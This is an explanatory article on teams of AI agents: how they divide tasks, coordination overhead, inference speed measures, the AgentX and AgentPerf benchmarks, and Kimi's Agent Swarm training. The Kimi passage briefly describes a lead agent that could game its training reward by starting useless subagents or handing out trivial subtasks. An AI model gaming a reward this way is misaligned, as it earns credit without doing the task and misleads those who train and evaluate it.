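# Teams of AI agents working together on one task, and whether throughput per user is the right measure of their speed

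## How a team of AI agents divides a task, and how its speed is counted

A team of AI agents is a group of running copies of a language model that work on one task at the same time. Each copy repeatedly writes some text, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, and reads the result. In 2026 such teams ranged from a handful of agents editing one program to about 10,000 working on a single mathematical proof. Developers build them mostly for speed, because independent parts of a task can be done at the same time, and partly because some tasks involve more text than one copy can hold.

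Companies that serve language models usually quote speed as tokens per second per user, the rate at which text reaches one person once the model has started to answer. This measure suits a chat, where one person waits for one stream of text. Someone using a team of agents waits on many streams, reads almost none of them, and cares when the finished result arrives. Benchmarks of agent traffic such as AgentX still report speed per user. How well that rate predicts the wait depends on how much of the task must be done in order and how much the agents have to coordinate.

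### What an agent is and what it can hold

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of a word. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by four things: a language model that does the reasoning, the tool calls it can make, a memory, and a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. The history begins with the task description. At each step the agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and both are added to the end of the history, which the model reads before its next step. When the history no longer fits in the context window, the system has to cut part of it.

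A single agent therefore works through a chain of steps, each of which waits for the one before. Its history also holds all the information it has about the particular task. A second agent has none of that information unless the system copies it over as text, and a text short enough to be useful leaves some of it out. Kim and colleagues call the loss from this compression a "coordination tax".

### Reading, writing and sharing a chip

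A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results for every token in the key–value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. Prefill requires heavy arithmetic, while decode requires much less but moves a lot of data from memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, confirmed on Nvidia A100 chips that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory bandwidth limits decode.

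In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast an A100 can serve a single request. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of it to generate each token. At about 2,039 gigabytes a second, this takes around 7 milliseconds, which limits a single request to about 145 tokens per second, however fast the chip can multiply. They also cite benchmarks in which a single request used 5–10% of the chip's effective capacity and large batches used 80–90%.

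Operators fill the idle capacity by serving many streams together. In continuous batching, which *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (2026) describes as standard practice, the chip advances many requests by one token in each short iteration, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the simplest version of the arithmetic. For a model of M parameters at p bytes each, b streams, memory bandwidth B and arithmetic speed C:

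time per token = max( p·M / B , 2·M·b / C )

Dividing that time by b gives the chip time per token. In a small batch the memory term is larger, so adding a stream reduces the chip time per token without slowing the other streams. In a large batch the arithmetic term is larger, so adding a stream slows them all and the chip time per token stays the same. On the A100's published figures, the arithmetic term overtakes the memory term at about 150 streams.

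In real systems, the trade-off between total output and the speed of each stream is gradual, with no such sharp corner. Erdil assumes short contexts and leaves the cache out of the formula. But the cache adds memory traffic for each stream, and agents with long histories have large caches. Wang and colleagues found that as they enlarged the batch, total output rose by less and less while each token took longer to arrive.

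An operator has to balance two rates. Throughput per chip, as the research firm SemiAnalysis defines it in *Throughput*, is the number of tokens per second that a system produces across all active requests, divided by the number of chips. Throughput per user, which SemiAnalysis covers in *Interactivity*, is the number of tokens per second that one user receives during decode, excluding the delay before the first token. At 50 tokens per second, the user receives a new token every 20 milliseconds.

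An operator can also spread one model over more chips to speed up each stream. The chips then have to exchange results at every layer of the model, which adds delay as their number grows, so there is a limit to a stream's speed no matter how much the operator spends. In Erdil's simple model, when reaching that limit takes many chips, a token at top speed costs about three times as much as the cheapest one. Customers also pay more for speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* runs the same model at up to 2.5 times the standard output rate for a higher price. At launch, The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* listed $150 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in Fast mode, against $25 at standard speed. Fast output from the newer Opus 5.5 costs $40 per million tokens.

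Lian and colleagues argue that systems serving agents should not sacrifice any throughput for responsiveness, since no human watches the tokens arrive. They replayed agent traffic with contexts of 64,000 tokens on eight Nvidia H20 chips. A typical production limit on the delay before the first token reduced output by 17%, from 5,130 to 4,260 tokens per second. The same limit reduced output by only 2% under traffic paced like human chat. They had removed every pause between an agent's requests, so the 17% loss is close to a worst case. Their argument holds for the first-token delay, which is a small part of a long session, but it is weaker for the rate at which later tokens are generated. By their own formula, the speed of a session with long outputs is the inverse of the time per token, and whoever needs the result has to wait for the whole session.

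### Five ways to arrange agents

Kim and colleagues compare one agent with four kinds of team, which differ in who passes information to whom. In the table, n is the number of agents and k is the number of steps each agent takes in a round of work. The number of rounds directed by a lead agent is r, the number of rounds of debate between peers is d, and the number of rounds of side messages is p. The formulas give orders of growth. The last column shows the measured coordination overhead relative to one agent.

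| Arrangement | Path of information | Model calls | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | none | k | 0% |
| Separate runs | each agent to a final merging step | nk + 1 | 58% |
| Lead with subagents | lead to each subagent and back | rnk + r | 285% |
| Peers | every agent to every other | dnk + 1 | 263% |
| Hybrid | lead and subagents, plus some peer messages | rnk + r + p | 515% |

Separate runs have an overhead of 58% even though their agents never exchange messages, presumably because the agents repeat work and their results have to be merged at the end. The percentages come from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and are better read as a ranking than as fixed values.

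In a team with a lead agent, the lead divides the task, starts subagents for the parts and merges their results. Each subagent has its own context window and returns a summary, which keeps the lead's window free for the main task. According to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), the weakness of this arrangement is that everything passes through the lead. If a subagent checking security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's work, the lead has to notice the connection and forward the finding, and details get lost after several handoffs.

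Agents in a team can also message each other directly instead of going through a lead agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for an experimental feature of its coding tool, describes teams in which every agent has a mailbox file that the others can write to. A lead still sets up the team and creates tasks, but agents can also pick the next open task from a shared list, and a file lock stops two of them from claiming the same one. Anthropic advises against using such teams for sequential work or for several edits to one file, and says they use considerably more tokens than a single session.

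A fifth arrangement, missing from the table, is a shared store (a database, folder or document) that all agents read and write, with no coordinator. All agents can see a finding as soon as one records it, and the work can continue if any one agent is lost. Anthropic describes a characteristic failure of this arrangement, the reactive loop, in which agents keep responding to one another and using tokens without making progress. A shared store therefore needs an explicit stopping rule, such as a time limit or a number of rounds without new findings. Many production systems mix arrangements, and Anthropic recommends starting with a lead and subagents. It adds in *Building multi-agent systems* that developers often use teams where one agent would do better.

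All of these can be classed as either live coordination, where agents exchange information while they work and one agent's findings can change what another does next, or separate runs, where they do not. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses separate runs, in which several agents attempt the same problem in isolation and another agent studies the finished attempts and composes an answer. Separate runs of this kind do not shorten the task, because each run does all of it and the merge cannot start until the slowest run finishes. They do improve the odds of a good answer, most clearly under best-of-N scoring, which counts a success if any run succeeds.

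Subagents under a lead agent may work separately or share what they find. They work separately if the lead sends out all the parts once and merges the results, but if it runs several rounds, one subagent's discovery can reach another through the lead. The product name doesn't show whether subagents work separately, since some Claude Code subagents can message each other directly.

### The critical path and Amdahl's law

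Time to result is the time from giving the task to having an accepted answer. The total throughput of a run is the output tokens per second summed over all the agents working for one user. A team's finishing time depends on its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. If ten agents work side by side and their results are then merged, the critical path consists of the slowest agent's work followed by the merge.

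For a task that splits evenly, the time with N agents is

T(N) = S + P/N + C(N)

where S is the time for the strictly serial part, P the time one agent would need for the rest, and C(N) the coordination overhead that falls on the critical path. Overhead grows with N, and fastest among peers, whose possible message channels multiply with the square of their number. With C(N) at zero, dividing one agent's time by the team's gives Amdahl's law, an old rule of parallel computing:

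speedup = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/N )

If p is the share of the work that can run in parallel, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p) however many agents join. That limit is twentyfold when 95% of the work is parallel and twofold when half of it is.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team got twenty small programming jobs, of which 90%, 50% or 20% could run in parallel. For five agents, the law allows speedups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, speedups followed that order and mostly stayed under the limits, with a median of 1.36 over all runs. When the agents had to divide the jobs among themselves, the median was 0.88, slower than one agent alone. They overwrote each other's files, started jobs whose prerequisites did not exist yet, and spent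 whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. However, an agent in a self-organized team that finished early could take over waiting work, so the typical wait for the slowest teammate was 1.4 seconds a round instead of 2.6. In the mostly serial tasks, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent for a speedup of 1.13. The jobs in this study were small and had known dependencies, whereas agents on a real project have to discover the dependencies as they work.

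*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) also extends Amdahl's law, adding a factor for how efficiently the agents coordinate. This factor lowers the predicted speedup, but adding agents still always helps a little. A median of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with a model in which more agents always help. An overhead term that grows with N, as in the formula above, allows for teams that are slower than their members.

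*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides the overhead into re-exploration, which is rediscovering what the lead agent already knew, and alignment, which is reconciling outputs that disagree over names, formats or interfaces. Its system splits a task into layers of independent parts and estimates how many output tokens each layer would need if its parts ran one after another and if they ran side by side. It runs a layer in parallel only if the serial estimate is at least 1.9 times the parallel one. To reduce both kinds of overhead, it starts each worker as a copy of the lead's session and sets shared conventions beforehand.

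On nine writing and programming tasks, all run with the same Claude model, SquidAgent produced 38.1 words per second, compared with 17.2 for one ordinary agent and 15.9 and 13.4 for two established parallel systems, MacNet and Flow. When Lin and colleagues removed the decision rule and let every eligible layer run in parallel, SquidAgent's average over four tasks fell from 42.9 to 29.1. Words per second favors long outputs, but SquidAgent also finished 2.6 times as fast as the single agent. A bigger concern is that Lin and colleagues used one of the nine test tasks to illustrate their choice of 1.9.

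The choice to measure work in tokens also has some support. The model's forecasts of how many tokens each part would need tracked the actual ranking fairly well (a correlation of 0.77), while its forecasts of time barely did (0.16). But tokens are a good proxy for time only when agents spend most of their time writing, since an agent waiting an hour for a test suite produces no tokens.

### Ten agents against one fast stream

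Suppose a task needs 1,000,000 output tokens, 20% of them strictly serial. Suppose also that every stream runs at 50 tokens per second, and that tool calls and reading take no time. One agent would then finish in 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours.

Ten agents share the parallel part, and each also writes 20,000 tokens of messages, plans and repeated work. The serial 200,000 tokens still take 4,000 seconds. The remaining 800,000 take 1,600 seconds when split ten ways, and the overhead, which all ten write at the same time, adds 400 seconds. The team finishes in 6,000 seconds and writes 1,200,000 tokens, an average of 200 per second. The rate is 50 tokens per second while one agent works through the serial part, and 500 once all ten are working.

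A single agent generating 200 tokens per second gives the user the same total throughput as the team, but it finishes in 5,000 seconds and writes 1,000,000 tokens. That is a sixth less time and a sixth fewer tokens than the team. The difference is entirely overhead, since time is tokens written divided by the average rate.

The measures differ more for larger teams. We can assume that each agent's overhead is 2,000 tokens per team member, which matches the 20,000 tokens for a team of ten.

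| Set-up | Time to result | Tokens written | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent at 50 tokens/s | 20,000 s | 1,000,000 | 50/s |
| 10 agents at 50 tokens/s | 6,000 s | 1,200,000 | 200/s |
| 1 agent at 200 tokens/s | 5,000 s | 1,000,000 | 200/s |
| 20 agents at 50 tokens/s | 5,600 s | 1,800,000 | 321/s |
| 100 agents at 50 tokens/s | 8,160 s | 21,000,000 | 2,574/s |

This team finishes soonest with twenty agents. A hundred agents write nearly thirteen times as many tokens per second as ten, but finish 36 minutes later. Total throughput alone is a misleading measure of the team's speed because it also counts the tokens agents write to communicate with each other.

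Throughput per user divides every term in the sum, so doubling each stream to 100 tokens per second halves the ten-agent team's time to 3,000 seconds, whereas doubling the number of agents saves only 400 seconds. But faster streams cost more. At the launch prices for Opus 4.6, counting output alone, the ten agents at standard speed would cost $30, while one agent in fast mode, at 2.5 times the speed, would cost $150 and take 8,000 seconds. The team stays cheaper on output as long as a fast token costs over 20% more than a standard one. The cost of having ten agents read their own histories is extra, and it can change which option is cheaper.

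## AgentX and AgentPerf: per-user speed in benchmarks of agent traffic

Companies that buy and sell AI hardware compare it largely by throughput per chip and throughput per user. In 2026, three benchmarks began to measure both under traffic from coding agents: AgentPerf, from the research firm Artificial Analysis, in June; AgentX, from SemiAnalysis, in August; and version 1.0 of MLPerf Endpoints, from the industry consortium MLCommons, in November. Earlier tests mostly sent independent requests of a fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In agent traffic, prompts grow from one request to the next, some requests can't start until others finish, and one session can have several requests running at once.

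### Replaying a recorded session

*AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark that replays real Claude Code sessions. SemiAnalysis staff sent their sessions through a proxy, a program that logs each request on its way to the model's provider. They collected over 8,000 sessions, which had cost more than $3 million in tokens, and published 393 of them as the test set.

SemiAnalysis cut each prompt into blocks of 64 tokens and replaced every block with a hash, an identifier computed from the block and everything before it, so the published data contain no prompts or code. Two prompts that begin with the same text also begin with the same hashes, which lets a server under test reuse its cache much as the original server could. During the replay, a load-testing tool called AIPerf fills the blocks with synthetic code and tool output.

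AIPerf treats each session as a graph of requests. A link between two requests means the second cannot start until the first has finished, and it carries a delay for the tool calls in between. A session without subagents is a single chain. When the main agent starts subagents, the graph branches, and each branch rejoins the main chain at the main agent's first request after its subagent finished. In one example from Quilici and colleagues, four subagents start from the same request. Two finish after 20 and 23 seconds and join at the main agent's request at 25 seconds, which does not wait for the other two. Those run until 46 and 50 seconds and join at 52.

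These joins are partly guesses, because timestamps show when a request started but not what it was waiting for. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that even the branches were invisible until Anthropic added an agent's identity to the requests that Claude Code sends. Without it, a session with several subagents looks the same as several unrelated conversations.

The median request in AgentX's test set has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. About 44% of the sessions (175) use subagents, with a median of four each. A typical subagent runs for a little over two minutes. SemiAnalysis included only sessions with at least 20 requests and at most 10 subagents running at once. AgentX therefore tests single agents and small teams, and its results may not apply to teams of hundreds.

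### Long prompts and the cache

Each request contains the agent's whole history so far, so the server has already processed nearly all of its input. Georgia Tech Systems for AI Lab's *Agentic Workloads for Inference Evaluation* measured this on a session of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in which three user messages led to 130 requests. In such sessions, consecutive requests can share 90–99% of their input.

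The lab then built synthetic sessions of a similar shape and ran them on an Nvidia H100 chip. With the cache on, the median delay before the first output grew from about 0.06 seconds to 0.33 seconds over a session. With the cache off, it grew from about 0.1 seconds to about 10 seconds by the time the prompt reached 100,000 tokens.

A server benefits from caching only if it still holds a session's history and sends the session to the chip that has it. In an AgentX run with 384 clients, a server with B300 chips found 91% of the prompt tokens in the chips' own memory. A server with B200 chips, which have less memory, found 73% there with about half as many clients, and loaded nearly 20% more from slower memory. Poor routing can also reduce reuse. One way of spreading the model MiniMax M3 over several chips reused 28.8% of the prompt tokens where 96.0% was possible, because sessions kept going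 to chips that did not hold their history.

Subagents make this harder because they usually start with a fresh context, so the server has to process their first prompts from the beginning, and several may start at once. Quilici and colleagues warn that such a burst can push the main agent's history out of the cache, which makes the main agent wait longer when it resumes.

### Clients, streams and users

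AgentX runs as a closed loop, in which each client sends its next request only after the earlier requests it depends on have finished and the recorded pause has passed. A faster server therefore gets further through its sessions during the measured hour and receives a slightly different mix of requests than a slower one.

The tester sets the number of clients, each of which is one coding session with all its subagents. The number of requests in progress varies during the test. Suppose 50 clients are active. If 45 of them have one request running each, and the other five each have four subagents running while their main agents wait, the server has 45 + 20 = 65 requests in progress. A moment later, it may have fewer than 50 if many clients are waiting for tools.

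It is no longer obvious who the "user" is in throughput per user. SemiAnalysis describes its main speed measure, p90 interactivity, as a client's generation speed, but calculates it from the delay between tokens within a single stream. The measure is one second divided by the delay that 90% of the measurements do not exceed. If a client has four subagents, each writing 50 tokens per second, it receives 200 tokens per second in total, but the benchmark reports 50.

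The figure also understates how often a team has to wait for a slow stream. Suppose one stream in ten is slower than the quoted speed. If slowdowns are independent, a main agent that waits for four subagents will have at least one slow one 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), and one that waits for ten will have at least one 65% of the time. Streams on one server tend to slow down together, so the real percentages are probably lower, but fewer than nine teams in ten would still get the quoted speed from all their subagents. SemiAnalysis says agent traffic exposes a version of this problem, in which parallel subagents can raise total throughput while one branch waits too long.

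### Reading the curve

AgentX repeats the test with different numbers of clients and plots each run as a point, with p90 interactivity on the horizontal axis and output tokens per second per chip on the vertical. Adding clients usually moves the point up and to the left because of the batching trade-off. SemiAnalysis publishes each system's Pareto frontier, the curve formed by the points that no other configuration of that system beats on both measures.

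SemiAnalysis recommends comparing systems at the speed users need, since a system can reach a very high peak output by running every stream very slowly. At 90 tokens per second per user on the model Qwen3.5 397B, Nvidia's chips delivered over 20 times the performance of AMD's, with both running the same serving software, SGLang. The gaps reflect software as much as chips, and they can change quickly. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X running SGLang matched Nvidia's B200 running another serving program, vLLM, on performance per dollar until about August 21, 2026, when improvements to vLLM put the B200 ahead.

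Since interactivity leaves out the wait for the first token, a server can score well by making each request wait and then generating tokens quickly. Quilici and colleagues say that Nvidia over-optimized for interactivity in this way on Qwen3.5, especially with its TensorRT-LLM software. They also describe a change to SGLang that made servers generate more tokens between batches of prompt processing. Output rose by 141% and the 99th-percentile delay between tokens fell by 97.3%, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

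### End-to-end normalized interactivity

To account for that wait, SemiAnalysis added an experimental measure. SemiAnalysis' *E2E Normalized Interactivity* defines it as the number of output tokens divided by the whole time from sending the request to receiving the last token. If F is the wait for the first token, t the time per token after that, and L the number of output tokens, then

end-to-end normalized interactivity = L / (F + L·t) = 1 / (t + F/L), approximately.

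"Normalized" only means that the measure accounts for the length of the output. AgentX's median output is 444 tokens, which takes about 9 seconds to write at 50 tokens per second. The end-to-end rate is 45 tokens per second with a 1-second wait before the first token, and 24 with a 10-second wait. Ordinary interactivity is 50 in both cases. An output ten times as long would still reach 45 after a 10-second wait, because the wait is spread over more tokens.

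Agents mostly write short outputs, and they wait at every request. Over a chain of 130 requests, such as the one in the OpenClaw session, a 5-second wait each time adds almost eleven minutes, none of which is included in ordinary interactivity.

SemiAnalysis says that the new measure heavily penalizes long waits and does not fully capture systems that run prefill and decode on separate chips. Companies that submit results therefore still optimize interactivity and first-token delay separately. The measure is also still a rate for one request, and it excludes the time spent on tools and the time a main agent spends waiting for its slowest subagent.

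MLPerf Endpoints uses an end-to-end rate as well. NVIDIA (2026) compared two of its own systems on the model Kimi K3, requiring an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user:

| System | Chips | Concurrent queries | Speed per user | Total output | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 48 | 48 | 56.2 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s | 60 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 32 | 1,024 | 50.4 tokens/s | 41,414 tokens/s | 101 kW |

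The newer system, whose results are provisional, produced about 410 tokens per second per kilowatt and the older one about 37, an elevenfold difference. The comparison slightly favors the newer system, because the older one was running faster than the minimum of 50 and might have served more queries at exactly that speed. MLCommons (2026) draws its curves as steps between verified points, which excludes speeds that a vendor could only estimate. This prevents what it calls "paper performance", but it also means that two systems rarely have points at exactly the same speed.

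### Agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that AgentPerf instead fixed a minimum speed and counted how many agents a system could serve at once without falling below it. Dividing that number by the power the chips drew gave agents per megawatt.

At launch, AgentPerf tested DeepSeek V4 Pro at three tiers of service: 20 tokens per second with a wait of at most 10 seconds for the first token, 60 with at most 5 seconds, and 180 with at most 3 seconds. Three quarters of the requests had to reach the speed, and 95% had to meet the limit on the wait. AgentX's p90 is stricter about speed, so 50 tokens per second in one benchmark is not equivalent to 50 in the other. To find the maximum number of agents a system could support, AgentPerf doubled the number until the system missed a target, then narrowed the range by repeated halving.

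Forkast reported that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 served 91,507 agents per megawatt at the 20-token tier, roughly 20 times as many as the older H200. That is about 11 watts per agent. Actual power use is higher, because Artificial Analysis measured only the chips and their memory, not the other processors, the network or the cooling.

Agents per megawatt is easy to interpret because each simulated agent works through its sessions one request at a time, so each agent is one stream and the speed floor applies to it directly. But a team of ten counts as ten agents whether its members help each other or repeat each other's work.

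Artificial Analysis has since replaced both the tiers and the headline measure. In September 2026, the *AA-AgentPerf* dashboard still led with concurrent agents per megawatt. By late November, it led with total throughput per megawatt against output speed, for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The current *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* sets no speed floors. It calls for tests at fixed numbers of agents and a Pareto frontier like the one in AgentX. One axis of the frontier is the speed that three quarters of requests reach.

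Total throughput in the new version includes input tokens, even those the server reads from its cache. Inputs in AgentPerf average about 27,000 tokens, while the median output is about 150, so almost all the tokens it counts are input. Counting input is reasonable for comparing hardware, because every system gets the same sessions and handling long histories is much of the work. But it would be a poor way to compare teams, since a team could raise its total just by sending longer histories.

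### What serving tests leave out

Neither AgentX nor AgentPerf measures whether an agent completed its task or how long the task took. AgentX by design cannot measure completion, because its text is synthetic. In the early version that NVIDIA's *InferenceX AgentX MVP Benchmark* documents, the replay tool sets the server to ignore the model's stopping signal and generate output of the full recorded length. Sessions also start between 25% and 75% of the way through, so that the cache is in a realistic state when measurement begins.

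The replay also fixes how the work is divided. If the original session used four subagents, every server gets the same four, with the same number of tokens to write. The results can show which server handles that traffic best, but not whether a different number of agents would have finished the task sooner.

SemiAnalysis keeps the two kinds of test apart because one measures the servers and the other measures the agent. A live agent may take a different path each time, so a server could look slow just because the agent chose a longer one. With a replay, differences come mostly from the serving system. SemiAnalysis tests task success in another benchmark, *GDPx*, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields and reports the cost per task. According to Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), the best model scored 12% at its release in November.

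A serving test that doesn't check content can't detect when a fast server gives wrong answers. A pure speed test would have missed a bug in SGLang, described by Quilici and colleagues, that put parts of the cache in the wrong place. In a test with prompts of 127,500 tokens, the model found 2 of 128 hidden facts before the fix and all 128 afterwards.

All three benchmarks partly guard against this. SemiAnalysis and Artificial Analysis check the accuracy of the systems they measure. MLPerf Endpoints compares the model's tool calls with reference values during the speed test, and separately tests the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. These checks show whether a server has damaged the model's work, but they do not time a task from start to accepted result. Quilici and colleagues acknowledge that people using agents often care more about how fast a task finishes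 than about how fast tokens arrive, and say they are working on a measure that accounts for this.

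## Claude Research and Kimi's Agent Swarm: one lead agent with parallel searchers

Web research suits a lead agent with subagents because many searches don't depend on each other and the results are fairly easy to merge. Anthropic built such a team in 2025 by writing detailed instructions for the lead. In 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a lead agent to divide the work itself.

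### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the Research feature of its Claude assistant. When a user asks a question, the lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context window, so the plan is kept if the system cuts the history. The lead then gives parts of the question to several subagents, which search in parallel and report what they find. After reading the reports, the lead either starts more subagents or writes the answer. A separate agent then adds the citations.

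On Anthropic's internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. This gain is relative, so the score could have risen from 40 points to 76 or from 10 to 19. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched sequentially and failed.

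Anthropic also found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) quotes the ratio of the two, which is 3.75 times a single agent's tokens. Since this is a ratio of averages, a team could use much more or much less than 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent given the same question.

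Anthropic also found that token use alone explained about 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The number of tool calls and the choice of model explained much of the rest. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*, upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

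These numbers make the 90.2% hard to interpret. If tokens explain most of the variance, a team that uses several times as many tokens should do better even if dividing the work doesn't itself help. Only a comparison using the same number of tokens can separate the two effects. But Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gives a reason not to dismiss the gain. A single agent would have to fit all those extra tokens into one context, and models in 2025 handled very long contexts poorly. On this view, a team is partly a way to use more tokens effectively.

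Teams can also save time and memory. Epoch AI cites Anthropic's finding that parallel tool calls cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. To see the effect on memory, suppose a task has five independent parts and each adds 20,000 tokens of history. A single agent ends with 100,000 tokens and averages 50,000 in its cache as it writes. Five subagents average 10,000 each, so the chip reads a fifth as much cache for every new token.

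### Why Epoch AI expected training to replace instructions

Willison (2025), a programmer who was skeptical of teams of agents until he read Anthropic's post, quotes the company's admission that its early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic fixed this by specifying in the lead agent's prompt how many subagents to start for each kind of question. It also defined the subagents' roles by hand.

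In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would soon abandon such rules. It compared them to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts to make models reason until developers trained models to do so without it. AI companies were already spending heavily on training compute and could use some of it to let agents practice working together. Trained agents should also handle unforeseen tasks better, since an agent that sees the task knows more about how to divide it than someone writing rules in advance.

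Epoch AI's case is weakest on how many tasks can be divided. It calls this an open problem but believes, without giving measurements, that most economically relevant tasks split into parts that need little shared context. It also concedes that price-sensitive customers may prefer a worse answer from one agent to a better one from a team.

### How Moonshot trained a lead agent

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and its Agent Swarm on January 27, 2026. The lead agent can start up to 100 subagents, which together can make about 1,500 tool calls. No human defines the subagents' roles in advance. The lead uses one tool to create a subagent, writing its name and instructions, and another to give it a task. When the subagent finishes, it returns a single message.

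The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training the lead by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the behavior that earned high rewards is made more likely. Only the lead is trained this way, while the subagents run on a fixed earlier version of the model. Their messages are treated in training like search results or other outside information.

Freezing the subagents avoids the problem of assigning credit. A team can give the right answer even if one subagent did poor work, or the wrong answer even if nine out of ten did well. If training rewarded or punished all of them for the final answer, it would often reinforce the wrong behavior. Freezing also keeps the subagents from changing while the lead learns to direct them. The drawback is that the subagents never learn to cooperate. The s³ project, by contrast, trains peers that have no lead.

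The reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, measures how good the final result is. Rewarding only this can lead to what the Kimi Team calls serial collapse, in which the lead stops delegating and does everything itself. An untrained lead divides tasks badly, so it probably gets more reward at first by working alone, and if it never delegates, it gets no practice at it. The term r_parallel counters this by rewarding the lead for starting subagents.

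But that reward creates the opposite failure, spurious parallelism, in which the lead starts many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team therefore added r_finish, which rewards the share of assigned subtasks that subagents complete. A lead could still earn it by handing out trivial subtasks. To keep both rewards from distorting the final behavior, the Kimi Team reduced their weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so that by the end only the quality of the result counted.

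The training tasks also encouraged delegation, because a single agent could hardly finish them within the allowed steps. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required reading long documents or downloading many files. The task prompts contained no instruction to work in parallel, although the description of the lead's delegation tool, published with the evaluation settings, includes advice to launch several agents at once "whenever possible". As training progressed, both accuracy and the average number of subagents working in parallel rose.

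### Critical steps

The limit on steps did not apply to the total number of steps that all agents took. The Kimi Team divided each run into stages. In a stage, the lead acts, usually for one step, and may start a group of subagents that work in parallel. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes. Adding up the stages gives

critical steps = Σ ( lead's steps in the stage + steps of the slowest subagent in the stage )

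This is the critical path from Amdahl's law, counted in steps instead of seconds. Suppose a research question needs 56 steps of searching. The lead first starts three subagents, which take 8, 12 and 20 steps. It then starts two more, which take 6 and 10 steps, to follow up on the results. Finally, it takes one step to finish. Each search stage counts as one step for the lead plus the steps of its longest subagent, so the total is (1 + 20) + (1 + 10) + 1 = 33 critical steps. The table compares this plan with three others.

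| Plan | Subagents' steps, first stage | Subagents' steps, second stage | Critical steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | none | none | 57 | 57 |
| Original plan | 8, 12, 20 | 6, 10 | 33 | 59 |
| Longest part split in two | 8, 12, 10, 10 | 6, 10 | 25 | 59 |
| Five extra subagents with nothing useful to do | 8, 12, 20, and five of 5 | 6, 10 | 33 | 84 |

Splitting the longest part saves 8 critical steps without adding any work. The five extra subagents don't reduce the count, because they finish before the slowest one. A limit on critical steps therefore pushes the lead to balance the parts. It doesn't discourage waste, because the plan with extra subagents takes 25 more steps in total than the original but has the same number of critical steps.

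Critical steps can be converted into time by multiplying their number by the time per step, which depends partly on throughput per user. Suppose each step produces 500 tokens at 50 tokens per second and then waits 5 seconds for a tool. A step takes 15 seconds, so the original plan takes 495 seconds and the better-balanced plan takes 375. Doubling throughput per user to 100 tokens per second reduces the original plan to 330 seconds. The effects of higher throughput and better balance multiply, so combining them would reduce the time to 250 seconds.

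Steps take different amounts of time. A lead may read a hundred reports in one step, processing far more text than a subagent checking one web page. A hundred subagents running at once can also slow each other down if they share busy chips. Critical steps measure how well a team has divided its work, but they are a good guide to time only when steps take similar amounts of time.

### The gain in accuracy

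On BrowseComp, Agent Swarm answered 78.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. Both used the same model and search, browsing and coding tools, but the comparison did not hold the number of tokens or steps equal. Agent Swarm's lead agent could take at most 15 steps, while each subagent it started could take up to 100.

The single agent and the swarm also differed in how they handled a full context window. The single agent had a window of 256,000 tokens, and the Kimi Team counted any question that overflowed it as a failure. When the team instead let the agent discard its history and continue, the score rose to 74.9%. This crude fix, which needs no subagents, accounts for 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap between them. The remaining 3.5 points are a fairer estimate of what the swarm added, though chance could explain some of them because each score comes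 from a single run.

The Kimi Team argues that a swarm is itself a way of managing context, because its subagents keep the details of their searches, whereas an agent that discards its history loses them. On BrowseComp, the swarm was more accurate than the agent that discarded its history and needed fewer critical steps. This is good evidence for the swarm when time is limited, but weaker evidence when tokens are limited, because the critical-step count includes only the slowest subagent's steps in each group.

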